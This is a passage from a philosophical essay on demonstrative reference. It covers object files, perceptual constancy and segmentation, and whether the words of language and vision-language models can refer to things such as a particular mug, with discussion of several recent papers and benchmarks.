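An object file adds a record of the object's features to this link. The idea comes from Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs. In their example, onlookers see something in the sky and take it first for a bird, then for a plane, then for Superman. They change their minds about what it is, but they are thinking about the same thing throughout. The visual system opens the file based mainly on the thing's location and motion, then adds colour, shape and other features as they become available. The file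 can persist even if any of these features changes.

The main evidence for indexes comes from multiple-object tracking. In a typical experiment, a screen shows identical shapes, and four blink to mark them as targets. All the shapes then move at random. When they stop, the experimenter singles out one shape and the participant says whether it was a target. People answer correctly about 85% of the time with four targets, but do much worse with five.

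Since the shapes look alike, participants can't pick out the targets by remembering what they looked like. Pylyshyn also cites computer simulations of another strategy, moving a single spotlight of attention from target to target and updating each one's remembered location, which succeeded no more than 30% of the time. He concludes that vision can follow about four objects without depending on attention.

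This conclusion depends on the assumption that attention works like a single spotlight. Nogueira de Carvalho cites an experiment by Edward Awh and Harold Pashler in which cues at several places improved performance at those places but not between them, which suggests that people can divide attention. Patrick Cavanagh and George Alvarez have proposed that people track each target with a separate focus of attention. If so, the limit of four may come from working memory.

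Indexes also don't easily explain why participants can usually tell that a shape was one of the targets but find it extremely difficult to say *which* target it was. If each target had its own index, participants should be able to tell the targets apart, as Plastic Man can tell his index finger from his ring finger. A defender could reply that the indexes keep the targets apart inside early vision, where the person can't consult them. But then it is hard to see how an index could give her a thought about one target rather than another. Ronald Rensink instead compares tracking to a closed hand that holds the targets as a group.

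Even if there are no indexes, something must divide the scene into things before attention can select one of them. Steven Yantis and his colleagues found that a new object appearing on a screen captures attention even when the experimenters hold brightness, colour and motion constant. Visual search experiments provide similar evidence. People quickly find a disc with a notch cut out of it, however many other shapes surround it. They are much slower if the disc looks whole but partly hidden behind another shape, apparently because early vision has already filled in the missing part.

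### Raftopoulos and Müller: segmentation fixes the referent

Object segmentation is the process that divides a scene into things. In *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*, Raftopoulos and Müller (2006) argue on both philosophical and empirical grounds that this process fixes the referent of a perceptual demonstrative.

The philosophical part is a regress argument. Suppose a description, such as "the white thing near the edge", connects "that mug" with the mug. The description contains concepts, and something has to connect those with the world too. If only further descriptions do this, the thought is never connected to the mug. So at some point the connection must be nonconceptual, meaning that a person can have it without having any concepts that describe the object.

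Empirically, segmentation seems to provide such a connection. It opens an object file for the mug using location, motion and, in complicated scenes, shape and colour, before the person recognises the thing as a mug. Raftopoulos and Müller distinguish *individuating* an object, or registering it as one separate and lasting thing, from *identifying* it as a thing of some kind. They imagine someone who has no concept that applies to what she sees, not even the concept of an object. She can still point and say "that" when asked what she is looking at. On their view, "that" refers to the thing for which her visual system has opened a file, even if an illusion makes her wrong about the thing's colour or shape.

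Files also explain how two people can have the same object in mind and still misunderstand each other. In an example from Brian Loar, Smith and Jones see the same man on their train every morning. One evening they are talking about him while he is being interviewed on television, but they don't realise it is him. Smith turns his attention to the screen and says "he is a stockbroker". Jones takes Smith to mean the man on the train. Jones has the right man but has not understood the remark, and what he hears in the interview gives him no reason to believe that the man on the train is a stockbroker. Raftopoulos and Müller say Jones has two files for one man because he has not followed the man's path from the train to the studio.

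Their disagreement with Campbell is largely about timing. Campbell relies on Treisman's theory that attention to a place binds the features found there into an object. They reply that the visual system individuates objects first and attaches features afterwards. According to Victor Lamme's measurements of brain activity, processing stays within the visual areas for roughly the first 150 milliseconds after something appears. Attention begins to affect processing at about 200 milliseconds, when those areas are already exchanging signals with areas involved in memory and planning.

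In *Reference, perception, and attention*, Raftopoulos (2009) uses this timing to argue that Campbell's position is inconsistent. Campbell holds that a person can refer to a thing without applying a sortal concept, which is a concept of a kind of thing, such as "mug" or "tiger". For example, archaeologists can refer to something they have dug up as "that" when they have no idea what it is. But if attention to objects always draws on memory and other cognitive centres, it also involves sortal concepts. Campbell therefore cannot say both that reference requires attention to objects and that reference comes before sortal concepts.

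Nogueira de Carvalho has a good reply. The timing shows at most that concepts can be active while a person attends to the mug, not that attention selects the mug *by means of* concepts. In Rensink's theory, for example, attention serves to stabilize the early results of vision, and one can explain how it does this without mentioning concepts.

A bigger problem for Raftopoulos is that these early results need stabilising. Segmentation produces what Rensink calls proto-objects. They fade after a few hundred milliseconds, and whatever next appears at the same place on the retina replaces them immediately. Segmentation alone therefore can't distinguish a mug that has stayed put from a second mug that someone has just put in its place, or follow a mug that moves. Nogueira de Carvalho proposes a hybrid in which segmentation separates the mug from its surroundings and attention keeps track of it.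 Thinking "that mug is chipped, so I'll use the other one" takes longer than a few hundred milliseconds, so some such addition seems unavoidable.

It is less clear that any of this is unconscious. On Lamme's theory, the feedback between visual areas that produces proto-objects also produces experience, though of a fleeting kind that people can't easily report. Raftopoulos and Müller concede that perceptual demonstratives require some consciousness and suggest that this fleeting kind would be enough, although they also write that perception doesn't depend on any form of awareness. So they object to Campbell's requirement that the consciousness be *attentive*. Someone who wants to drop the requirement of experience altogether has to add that experience plays no part in fixing the referent. Raftopoulos and Müller's explanation gives it no part, since it mentions only causes, information and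 files.

### Burge: reference through constancy

Burge thinks that perceiving an object is already a way of referring to it, and that many animals without language or concepts can do this. His book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) distinguishes perception from the registration of stimuli, such as an amoeba's sensitivity to light. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, he thinks a perceptual state has two parts. One singles out a particular thing and the other attributes something to it, roughly as in the phrase "that white thing".

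According to Burge, perception has to overcome the fact that what reaches the eye is compatible with many different scenes. An object of height h at distance d takes up a visual angle of 2 arctan(h/2d). A mug 10 centimetres tall at one metre takes up about 5.7 degrees, as does a jug 20 centimetres tall at two metres. If a viewer steps back from the mug to two metres, the angle falls to about 2.9 degrees, yet the mug does not seem to shrink. Perceptual constancy is the ability to perceive a thing or property as the same while the stimulation changes. People have constancies for size, shape and colour, among others. Burge holds that constancies are sufficient for perception, and conjectures that they are also necessary.

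The visual system achieves constancy by favouring the causes that are most likely in its normal environment. Burge calls the regularities it follows "formation principles". The perceiver doesn't know or apply them, and nothing in her visual system represents them. Burge compares them to Kepler's laws, which describe the motion of the planets even though nothing in the solar system represents those laws.

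Burge rejects the view, held in different forms by Strawson and Quine, that a thinker can refer to an object only if she grasps general conditions under which it counts as the same one again. He thinks they required the individual to do what her visual system does for her. He also finds serious faults in the arguments that led Evans to connect perception with consciousness, and consciousness with propositional thought.

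One difficulty is that the properties Burge allows vision to represent, such as shape, colour and motion, do not obviously include *being an object*. Elizabeth Spelke has suggested that we apprehend objects only after perception has finished. Burge answers that there are clear cases of perceiving objects within a single sense, but the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that such cases might still be rare. The evidence about segmentation supports Burge, because it suggests that vision divides the scene into things very early.

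### Does thought inherit what perception refers to?

Even if perception refers to the mug, it does not follow that the thought "that mug is chipped" also refers to it. Burge says thought can take over the referents of perception. In *A puzzle about seeing for representationalism*, Openshaw and Weksler use the name Face Value for the general principle that if someone's perceptual experience is about an object, she can make a judgement about that object by attending and taking the experience at face value.

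Openshaw and Weksler test Face Value with a case from Elizabeth Anscombe. A woman looks into a stereoscope that shows each eye a different matchbox. The matchboxes are exactly alike, and she seems to see just one. They hold that she sees both, since her experience would change if either matchbox turned red. They also accept that a person's visual experience is about whatever she sees. So by Face Value, she should be able to judge something about each matchbox. But when she thinks "that is yellow", nothing connects her thought with one matchbox rather than the other.

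She could perhaps make a vaguer judgement that is true of both matchboxes, such as "an object in front of me is yellow". A modified version of the case adds a disguised mirror to rule this out. The two matchboxes are now off to the side, and they are white but lit by a yellow light. A yellow matchbox happens to be behind the mirror, where she seems to see one. Her vague judgement is true of that matchbox, which she can't see, and false of the two she does see.

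Openshaw and Weksler find two kinds of solution promising. One is to give up Face Value in such cases. Perhaps one part of a perception, like one part of a picture, can be about any number of things, whereas "that" in a thought refers to one thing at most. Or perhaps a person can see two things while giving them only one "slot" of attention. The other solution is to say that her thought has several contents, one about each matchbox. They consider this the least revisionary answer, though it means that she can think about each of two matchboxes while believing there is only one.

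On any of these answers, thought can still inherit its referent when someone sees a single mug normally. But in the stereoscope case, both matchboxes are causally linked to the visual system, so such a link isn't enough for a thought about one object rather than another. Face Value concerns experience, so it doesn't support the idea that thought can inherit a referent from an unconscious state. Smithies would deny that it can, because he thinks unconscious information gives a person no immediate justification for beliefs about the mug. Defenders of the unconscious link therefore need their own account of how early vision feeds into thought. An obvious candidate is Evans's idea that a person forms beliefs directly from perceptual information.

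### Why the mug and not the light?

All the views in this section rely on a causal chain that runs from the mug, through the light it reflects, to the retina and then to an object file. The file carries information about every link in the chain. Why is it about the mug rather than the light or the pattern on the retina?

Fred Dretske considers a thermostat that measures temperature only by the bending of a metal strip. We can say equally well that it responds to the room's temperature or to the curve of the strip. Dretske then adds a second route, a column of mercury that also controls the furnace. The two routes have only the room's temperature in common, so that is what the thermostat responds to. Robert Brandom objects that it might instead be responding to the condition "the strip is bent *or* the mercury is high". He thinks only a term's role in reasoning can rule this out, which would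 exclude any creature that doesn't reason from referring to objects.

Raftopoulos and Müller try to explain reference without appealing to reasoning. They point to constraints built into early vision, such as that neighbouring elements belong together and that bodies move rigidly. These constraints explain why vision opens one file for a mug and not separate files for its handle and its body. Raftopoulos and Müller use the same constraints to answer Quine's puzzle, in which a speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and might mean either the rabbit or its undetached parts. But the constraints help much less with Brandom's objection. They operate on patterns of stimulation, so someone could still claim that the file is about any pattern that satisfies them.

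Constancy gives a better reason to choose the mug. As the person walks round the table, the pattern on her retina changes continually while her perception of the mug's shape stays the same, so no single pattern corresponds to that perception. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote Peter Schulte's summary of research on frogs with a similar result. Scientists first thought that certain cells in the frog's retina detected bugs by responding to small dark spots. Later work showed that the frog's feeding response depends on the size of the object rather than the size of the spot. Frogs usually ignore a small spot caused by a large, distant object, but they do snap at a large spot caused by a small, close one.

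Brandom could still reply that the frog responds to this spot at this distance, or that spot at that distance, and so on through a very long list. Burge answers that psychology explains the frog's states by the sizes of things in its environment. He brings biology into the account by adding that such an explanation gives priority to whatever matters for eating, mating, moving about and escaping danger.

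Philosophers such as Dretske and Ruth Millikan argue that a state is about whatever it has the biological function of indicating, and that it has this function because indicating that thing helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. This seems to rule out the list of retinal patterns, since frogs live on flies. But every frog that caught a fly also had one of those patterns, so the account must add that the fly explains the frog's success and the pattern was only a means to it.

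Burge accepts that perceptual states have functions but denies that functions explain accuracy. An animal might do better if its predator detector went off too often, for example because the false alarms made the animal stronger and more agile, so the detector could be useful even when it was wrong.

Adams and Maher think constancy does not explain accuracy either. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, and it can misfire, but Burge would not call it a representation. A constancy mechanism indicates something further away, but they ask why distance should matter, given that the pattern on the retina is just as real as the mug. They also argue that a system is answerable for its accuracy in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it gets things wrong. A window that "should be shut" can't shut itself, and they think constancy mechanisms are much the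 same. Even healthy constancy mechanisms often produce a size between an object's real size and the size of its image, an effect called under-constancy. That makes it less clear that the mechanism tracks the mug's real size.

These objections are stronger against Burge's claim that constancy is sufficient for representation than against the more modest claim that it favours the mug over the retina. But neither constancy nor function can distinguish between two mugs of the same size and shape, because both mugs would produce the same response and serve the same purpose. To distinguish them, Burge appeals to causation, requiring that an accurate perception be caused by the thing it is a perception of. So the view needs constancy or function to determine which link in the causal chain is represented, and it needs the particular chain to determine which mug that is.

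### What a machine would need

If experience plays no part in fixing the referent, a machine could in principle have the link too. It would need internal states that separate the mug from its surroundings, stay with it as it moves or changes in appearance, and track its real properties even when the pixels change. A position ID is an internal vector that marks an object by its place in the image. Like a visual index, it ignores colour and shape, but an index is supposed to stay with its object when the object moves. A single photograph isn't enough to test whether a state would stay with its object in this way.

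A photograph also adds the camera and the image file to the causal chain, so we can ask whether a model's state indicates the mug or the pixels, just as we could ask about the retina. Constancy offers the same kind of answer as before if the state stays the same across photographs of the mug from different angles and in different light. The argument from function is harder to apply to a model. Training strengthens whatever leads to correct outputs, which is something like selection, but the model doesn't eat or flee, and it doesn't drink from the mug. If it has learned only to give the right text for the right pixels, it is not obvious that its states have the function of indicating mugs rather than patterns of pixels.

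Researchers have begun to test models for constancy. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models in 236 experiments on colour, size and shape, including image and video versions of classic psychology tasks. Performance varied considerably between the three, and results for shape did not follow those for colour and size. This fits Burge's view that each constancy has its own principles, but it means that success with colour is poor evidence of success with shape. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) compares how people and models judge materials as lighting and surroundings change. People and models largely agreed on which cases were difficult. The best models' judgements of gloss also shifted with the lighting much as people's do, but these models differed from people in how sensitive they were to changes in appearance caused by the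 scene.

A vision-language model may answer correctly in such a test by reasoning. For example, it might have learned from text that a white mug looks yellow under a yellow lamp, and infer the mug's colour from that. Burge's constancies belong to the perceptual process itself and involve no reasoning. This problem doesn't arise for the network in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026), which is a specialised colour-constancy model and not a chatbot. Its performance stayed close to people's under different coloured lights, whereas some standard algorithms corrected for the light far too much or too little. But a network can correct colours without picking out a mug, so this kind of constancy can exist without reference to any object.

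Some tests with "constancy" in the name don't measure constancy. The form-constancy experiment in *Do You See Me* (2025) tests whether a model can detect a slight rotation of a square. Accuracy was zero for squares 7 pixels wide and still zero at 28 pixels, twice the assumed width of an image patch. This weakness is striking, but the task is to notice a small change, whereas shape constancy means perceiving the same shape despite a change of view.

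Segmentation needs its own tests, and *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) examines two of the principles by which people group parts into wholes: closure, which completes an interrupted outline, and similarity. It covers 15 vision encoders and 30 larger models. Some of the commercial models were both accurate and close to human judgements, but many were not, and models that grouped things as people do in one task often didn't in another. Models might divide scenes into objects differently from people, which the view allows as long as a model's states correspond to whole mugs. A model can give accurate answers without meeting that condition.

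## The view that reference can be borrowed through language

A person can talk about a mug she has never seen if someone has told her about it. People talk this way about most things, including ancient kings and electrons. Externalists about reference explain this by saying that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as how the word reached her. The causal theory of names is one such theory. If it is right, a language model with no camera might produce words that refer to things because people have already used those words for them.

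### Luke, Peano and the ants

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) describes Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads one sentence claiming that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts the claim to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke's message is false, because it is about Peano. If "Peano" had meant "whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the message would have been about Gödel, and true.

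Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong. He might infer that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but that could be wrong too. Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that both men went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and got their present names later. Luke would still be talking about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other speakers to that man. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast his message with a trail of ants that happens to look like the same sentence. The trail doesn't refer to Peano, because nobody's use of the name led to it.

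The same seems to hold for some common nouns. Hilary Putnam pointed out that someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech. He thought this was partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who know the difference. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet their words referred to different liquids.

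Sceptics about language models often argue that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that no arrangement of symbols determines what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the second point but reply that the strings in a model's training data come from people who used them to refer, and that this history can determine the referent even if the model has no access to it. So if a model trained on Luke's article writes that Peano proved the theorem, whom the name refers to depends on whether the model's use of it goes back to Peano in the right way.

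They don't claim to have shown that it does. Their main evidence is that models converse in fairly ordinary ways, so the models look more like members of our speech community than the ants do. They limit the claim to words and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages, some about Peano. Most people would probably say that he refers to Peano, so a lack of contact with the wider world doesn't seem to prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" he presumably means it. Someone who thinks reference requires intentions can agree that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that a model's words refer.

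### Koch: training in place of an intention

In Saul Kripke's version of the causal theory, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she has not borrowed the name's original reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention can be very slight, since young children use names successfully without any clear idea of reference or of a speech community. They leave open whether a language model could have even that slight an intention.

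Kripke requires that someone learning a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person she learned it from. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and argues that they can borrow reference without this intention. On his account, a person who has learned a name mostly uses it automatically, and her uses keep the borrowed reference as long as she hasn't decided to use the name differently. Her intention when she first learns the name makes her future uses continuous with other people's. Koch thinks that training does this for a model, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them, and a model built this way won't decide to use a name for something else.

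This is a reasonable reading of Kripke, though training may ensure less continuity than Koch's argument requires. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token. When a name appears often in the training data, predicting well requires keeping facts about its bearer separate from facts about other people. But if two obscure chemists share a name, a model could confuse the two and predict hardly any worse. Koch does require that the training data be large and good enough, and people also mix up namesakes.

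The argument covers proper names and what Koch calls paradigm terms, which apply to anything of the same kind as certain samples. "Water", for example, applies to anything that is the same liquid as the samples people call water. Paradigm terms include words for natural kinds, such as "gold", "tiger" and "electron", and words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard". "Mug" might be one too, if people use it for anything of the same sort as some familiar examples.

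Koch also considers Gareth Evans's rival theory that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Evans meant the speaker's beliefs, but Koch suggests that a model's stored statistics about the words surrounding a name could take their place. The name would then refer to the main source of the information the writers of the training texts associated with it.

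Koch accepts that a text-only model can't introduce a name by pointing at something, though he thinks it could introduce one by giving a description. A model could also pick up a name from a user, but he says the name would keep its reference only within that chat, because developers generally don't add conversations to the training data.

### Baggio and Murphy: which words, and who refers?

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to call a machine's statements true or false. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, it would be hard to say that the biography got Peano's life wrong. Baggio and Murphy accept that the externalist argument works for a narrow class of expressions, but object that Mandelkern and Linzen write as if it worked for words in general.

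Baggio and Murphy ask what "democracy" or "love" could trace back to, and answer that such words lead to concepts rather than to things in the world. Koch's account of paradigm terms offers a partial reply, since people can point to examples of democracies much as they can to examples of money. Words such as "here", "now", "us" and "that" are more difficult because they need a speaker in a particular place. Baggio and Murphy ask what location a language model has that "here" could refer to. Koch doesn't claim to cover these words, and neither of the externalist papers explains how a model could borrow the reference of "that".

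Baggio and Murphy's more general objection is that people refer by using words, as P. F. Strawson argued in 1950, and words themselves don't refer at all. Baggio and Murphy think Luke's message is in itself just a pattern on a screen and gives a reader exactly the same kind of evidence as the ants' trail, except that the reader suspects Luke had something in mind.

But the reader could be wrong. If she mistook Luke's message for a software fault, he would still have said something false about Peano, and if she mistook the ants' trail for a message, the ants would still have said nothing. So the difference can't depend only on what the reader thinks. Baggio and Murphy can answer that it depends on Luke's intention, since they think he says something only if he means to. The dispute then returns to whether borrowing requires an intention.

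Another objection is that models process tokens, which often aren't words. GPT-4's tokeniser, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history of use as an English word. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives a good reply. A photocopier responds to ink rather than words, yet its copy of a page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare. The units a machine works with don't matter as long as it reliably turns words into words.

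In another objection, Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think such a model would have no philosophical significance, however fluent it became. An externalist can agree, because nobody has ever used the accidental trails to refer to anything. If anything, the example suggests that the history of the training data matters more than the model's fluency.

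Baggio and Murphy end with a compromise in which a machine's text can be *about* electrons, and so true or false, without the machine or its words referring to electrons. This keeps what they wanted from reference. But something must make the text about electrons, and the obvious candidate is how people have used the word "electron". For words like this, the compromise is close to what externalists already believe.

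### Does borrowing require an intention to borrow?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, which language models lack. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

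They accept that a speaker can borrow a name while knowing almost nothing about its bearer, but they follow Kripke in requiring that the speaker intend to defer to other speakers. This intention doesn't have to be a conscious decision. A student who reads about Peano acquires a concept of him, and that concept explains why she later uses the name. If she then calls her aardvark "Peano", her concept of the aardvark explains those uses. They call this kind of link between a concept and a person's speech an implicit intention.

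They give several reasons for thinking that models lack implicit intentions:

- Tokenisation throws away information about which strings are meaningful units.
- The letters of "bat" produce the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- Developers train models to predict tokens, so a model's intentions, if it had any, would be about tokens.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks the data as language.

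The claim about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the first layer. Later layers add information from the surrounding words, so the running vector at "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an earlier language model, which found that the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. A model might therefore contain something like Sita's two concepts of a bat, and these might explain which words it produces. Whether this is true depends on the model's internal workings, and one can't infer it from the fact that developers trained the model to predict tokens.

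Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a cluster of vectors still has countless possible interpretations. An externalist would say that the word's history determines which one is right. They respond that causes are everywhere, and that an effect doesn't represent something just because that thing caused it. This is the same problem as with the thermostat and the bent metal strip, and a word's history doesn't solve it for a model's internal states. But Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is about the words a model produces, which can refer even if no single internal state does.

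Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same weights as one trained on ours and produce the same outputs. They argue from this that models respond to statistical patterns and not to whether text is intelligible. The case doesn't show that the words of both models lack referents, since an externalist can treat it like Twin Earth, where people with the same beliefs use "water" for different liquids because of where they live. It does count against the view that the weights alone determine what a model's words refer to.

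Anyone who holds that the outputs are meaningless must explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and choose the most helpful interpretation. When a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the reader assumes that "bat" means the animal because the sentence would otherwise be useless. People may well read such answers this way. But this account has the result that Baggio and Murphy wanted to avoid, since a chatbot's false claim about Peano would be false only within the pretence.

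### Names that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a system without beliefs or intentions can still produce a great deal of meaningful text. They call the reference of its words derivative, because it depends on someone else's. For example, if a page about Shakespeare blew into a broken photocopier, the accidental copies would still refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald then raise the problem that a model can hardly borrow the reference of a name that nobody has used before.

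Lederman and Mahowald think a new sentence needs more than copied words to have meaning. If a program picked words at random from its training texts and printed "Shakespeare", the word would, in their view, refer to the poet. But if it happened to print a whole sentence about his birth, they think the sentence would mean nothing, because its words came together by chance. Modern models reliably produce intelligible text when developers train them on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence allows even a completely new sentence to have a derivative meaning.

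The view that reference can be borrowed through language doesn't explain new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for the person and state true facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre, although probably no training text uses it for him. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. The parts did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to manage this, but they assume success and do not measure how often it happens.

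They consider whether the reference could come from the intentions of some human being, and find a difficulty with each candidate:

- **People who rate answers during training.** A model that never had this training could probably invent names too.
- **The model's creators.** Another team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- **The user.** A random process might produce the same prompt by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
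- **The reader.** She could equally well understand words that the wind had formed in sand, and those refer to nothing.

They find the appeal to the reader the most promising of these, but they think a simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On that theory, the invented names are evidence that the model has intentions. Someone who rejects interpretationism has much less reason to think so.

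Invented names are a harder case for Koch than inherited ones. He could say that the model has introduced the name by description. All the words in the description have borrowed referents, and "Marion Starlight" refers to whoever fits it. But a person who introduces a name this way stipulates what it will stand for, and it is unclear what could replace the stipulation in a system with no mental states. The description also fits Robespierre badly, because the famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. If the name still refers to Robespierre, either he must fit the description better overall or something in the model must have selected him.

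### Kinds of grounding and referential profiles

The objections so far combine several connections between language and the world as if they were one. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, adopts a list of five kinds of grounding from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it stands for. Sensorimotor grounding connects it with sensing and movement, relational grounding with other words, and epistemic grounding with stored knowledge. Communicative grounding is the coordination of understanding between people in a conversation.

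Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding requires an internal state with the function of carrying information about the thing, a requirement they share with Dretske and Millikan. Training might give a model's states that function. They argue that grounding doesn't require a body or a camera, but that relations among words can't supply it on their own. Their condition is stricter than Mandelkern and Linzen's because it applies to the model's internal states as well as to its words.

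Rhee accepts that people pass on reference through language, but thinks a single link between word and object is not enough to explain how anyone uses a word. He proposes that a speaker has a *referential profile*, an organised set of ways of describing a thing, telling it apart from others, drawing conclusions about it and correcting mistakes. "Paris" can bring to mind a capital city, the Louvre or a childhood trip. Two speakers can understand each other if their profiles overlap enough, even if they imagine quite different things. Human writing contains traces of these profiles, and Rhee argues that training turns the traces into stable numerical patterns. A model that distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas has selected the right profile for the context. He regards any reference a model achieves this way as derivative and unlike human reference.

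A speaker doesn't need a rich profile to borrow a name, since Luke has almost no profile of Peano. Profiles are more useful for explaining how a model could pick out the right bearer of an ambiguous name without the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. They are less useful for explaining reference to a particular mug, because a profile such as "white, chipped, on a kitchen table" fits thousands of mugs, and a model that has only read a user's message may know nothing else about her mug.

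### Taking over a user's "that mug"

A name keeps its referent when it passes from one user to another. The training texts that mention Giuseppe Peano by name all refer to one man, whereas those that contain "that mug" refer to many different mugs, and some to none. A model can learn from these texts what mugs are and how people use "that", but not which mug to refer to now. Koch's mechanism doesn't help, because using "that" as the training texts do means using it for different objects on different occasions.

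The conversation can supply a much shorter chain. In the earlier example, a user writes about "that mug" and the chatbot warns, "that mug could cut your lip". Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish demonstrative pronouns from anaphoric ones, which take their reference from earlier words. In "Sita dropped the plate. It shattered", the word "it" refers to whatever "the plate" refers to. One can read the chatbot's "that mug" the same way. The user saw the mug and picked it out, and the chatbot's phrase refers back to hers. This resembles Koch's case of a name that a chatbot picks up from a user, and the reference would likewise last only as long as the chat.

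Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that anaphora requires intentions too. They give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers assume that Maya was wearing the glasses, but if Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, "she" could easily be Sita. A human speaker would have meant one or the other. But if a user mentions a chipped mug and a cracked one, and the chatbot replies "I'd throw that mug away", there may be no fact about which mug the reply refers to.

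When the user has mentioned only one mug, this kind of ambiguity doesn't arise, so the objection has to rest on the general claim that no word means anything without an intention behind it. Koch's argument challenges that claim. Even when the user has mentioned two mugs, the chatbot's internal states might connect its phrase more strongly with one earlier mention than with the other, and researchers could look for this.

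A chatbot that borrows a demonstrative also inherits the user's mistakes. If she only dreamed about the mug she is describing, the chatbot's "that mug" refers to nothing. If she puts the mug away, takes out another and asks whether "that mug" is safe, she has started a new chain of reference. A chatbot that keeps warning her about the chip may still be referring to the first mug.

None of this gives the chatbot a demonstrative thought. Mulligan claims that a hearer who doesn't perceive the object grasps only a general thought. This claim is about what the hearer thinks, so it is compatible with the chatbot's words referring to the mug.

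### Starting a new "that mug"

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of her kitchen and asks whether anything looks unsafe. The model answers, "That mug has a chip in it." Nobody has mentioned a mug, so "that mug" has no earlier phrase to refer back to.

The model could have written "the white mug nearest the window has a chip in it". Its words would then have borrowed their meanings from the training texts. But using this description avoids the demonstrative without explaining it. The description also has the same weakness as the one of Marion Starlight, because a small mistake about the window could make it apply to the wrong mug or to none.

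Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that a speaker doesn't have to point if an object is salient enough, so a model's inability to point doesn't show that it can't refer. But with four similar mugs in the photograph, salience may not single one out. On Siegel's view, the speaker would need an intention anchored in perceiving the mug. Someone who thinks an unconscious link is enough would look for one from the mug through the photograph to the model's answer. On either view, a model that has borrowed the word "mug" still needs something else to determine which mug it refers to.

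When a text-only model opens a story with "That mug on the shelf had belonged to his father," no earlier phrase or photograph identifies a mug. The words have as long a history as any others in English, but "that mug" doesn't refer to any real mug.

### "This one" and "that one"

English speakers often say "this one" for something close to them and "that one" for something farther away. A listener sitting opposite has to judge the distance from the speaker's position, so the two phrases are a convenient test of perspective-taking in vision-language models. Suppose a photograph shows a woman at the far end of a table. A blue mug is beside her, and a red mug is near the camera. She says "this one is mine", and the researcher asks the model which mug she means. If the model chooses the red mug, it may have judged distance from the camera. If it chooses the blue mug, and switches to the red one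 when the woman sits at the near end, its answers depend on where she is.

Such a test needs human answers for comparison, because distance isn't the only factor. People also use "this one" for something they are holding or have just mentioned, and they may disagree about a mug in the middle of the table.

Even a perfect score would not settle whether the model refers to the blue mug. The model could follow the rule "choose the mug nearest the speaker", a description that would fit any mug beside her. If the question includes where everyone is sitting, the model could even answer correctly without using the photograph. The woman has already referred to the mug, so the model only has to work out which of two candidates she meant. Failure would be inconclusive too, since a child who confuses "this" and "that" can still be talking about the mug in her hand.

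## Whether the model's answer depends on the image at all

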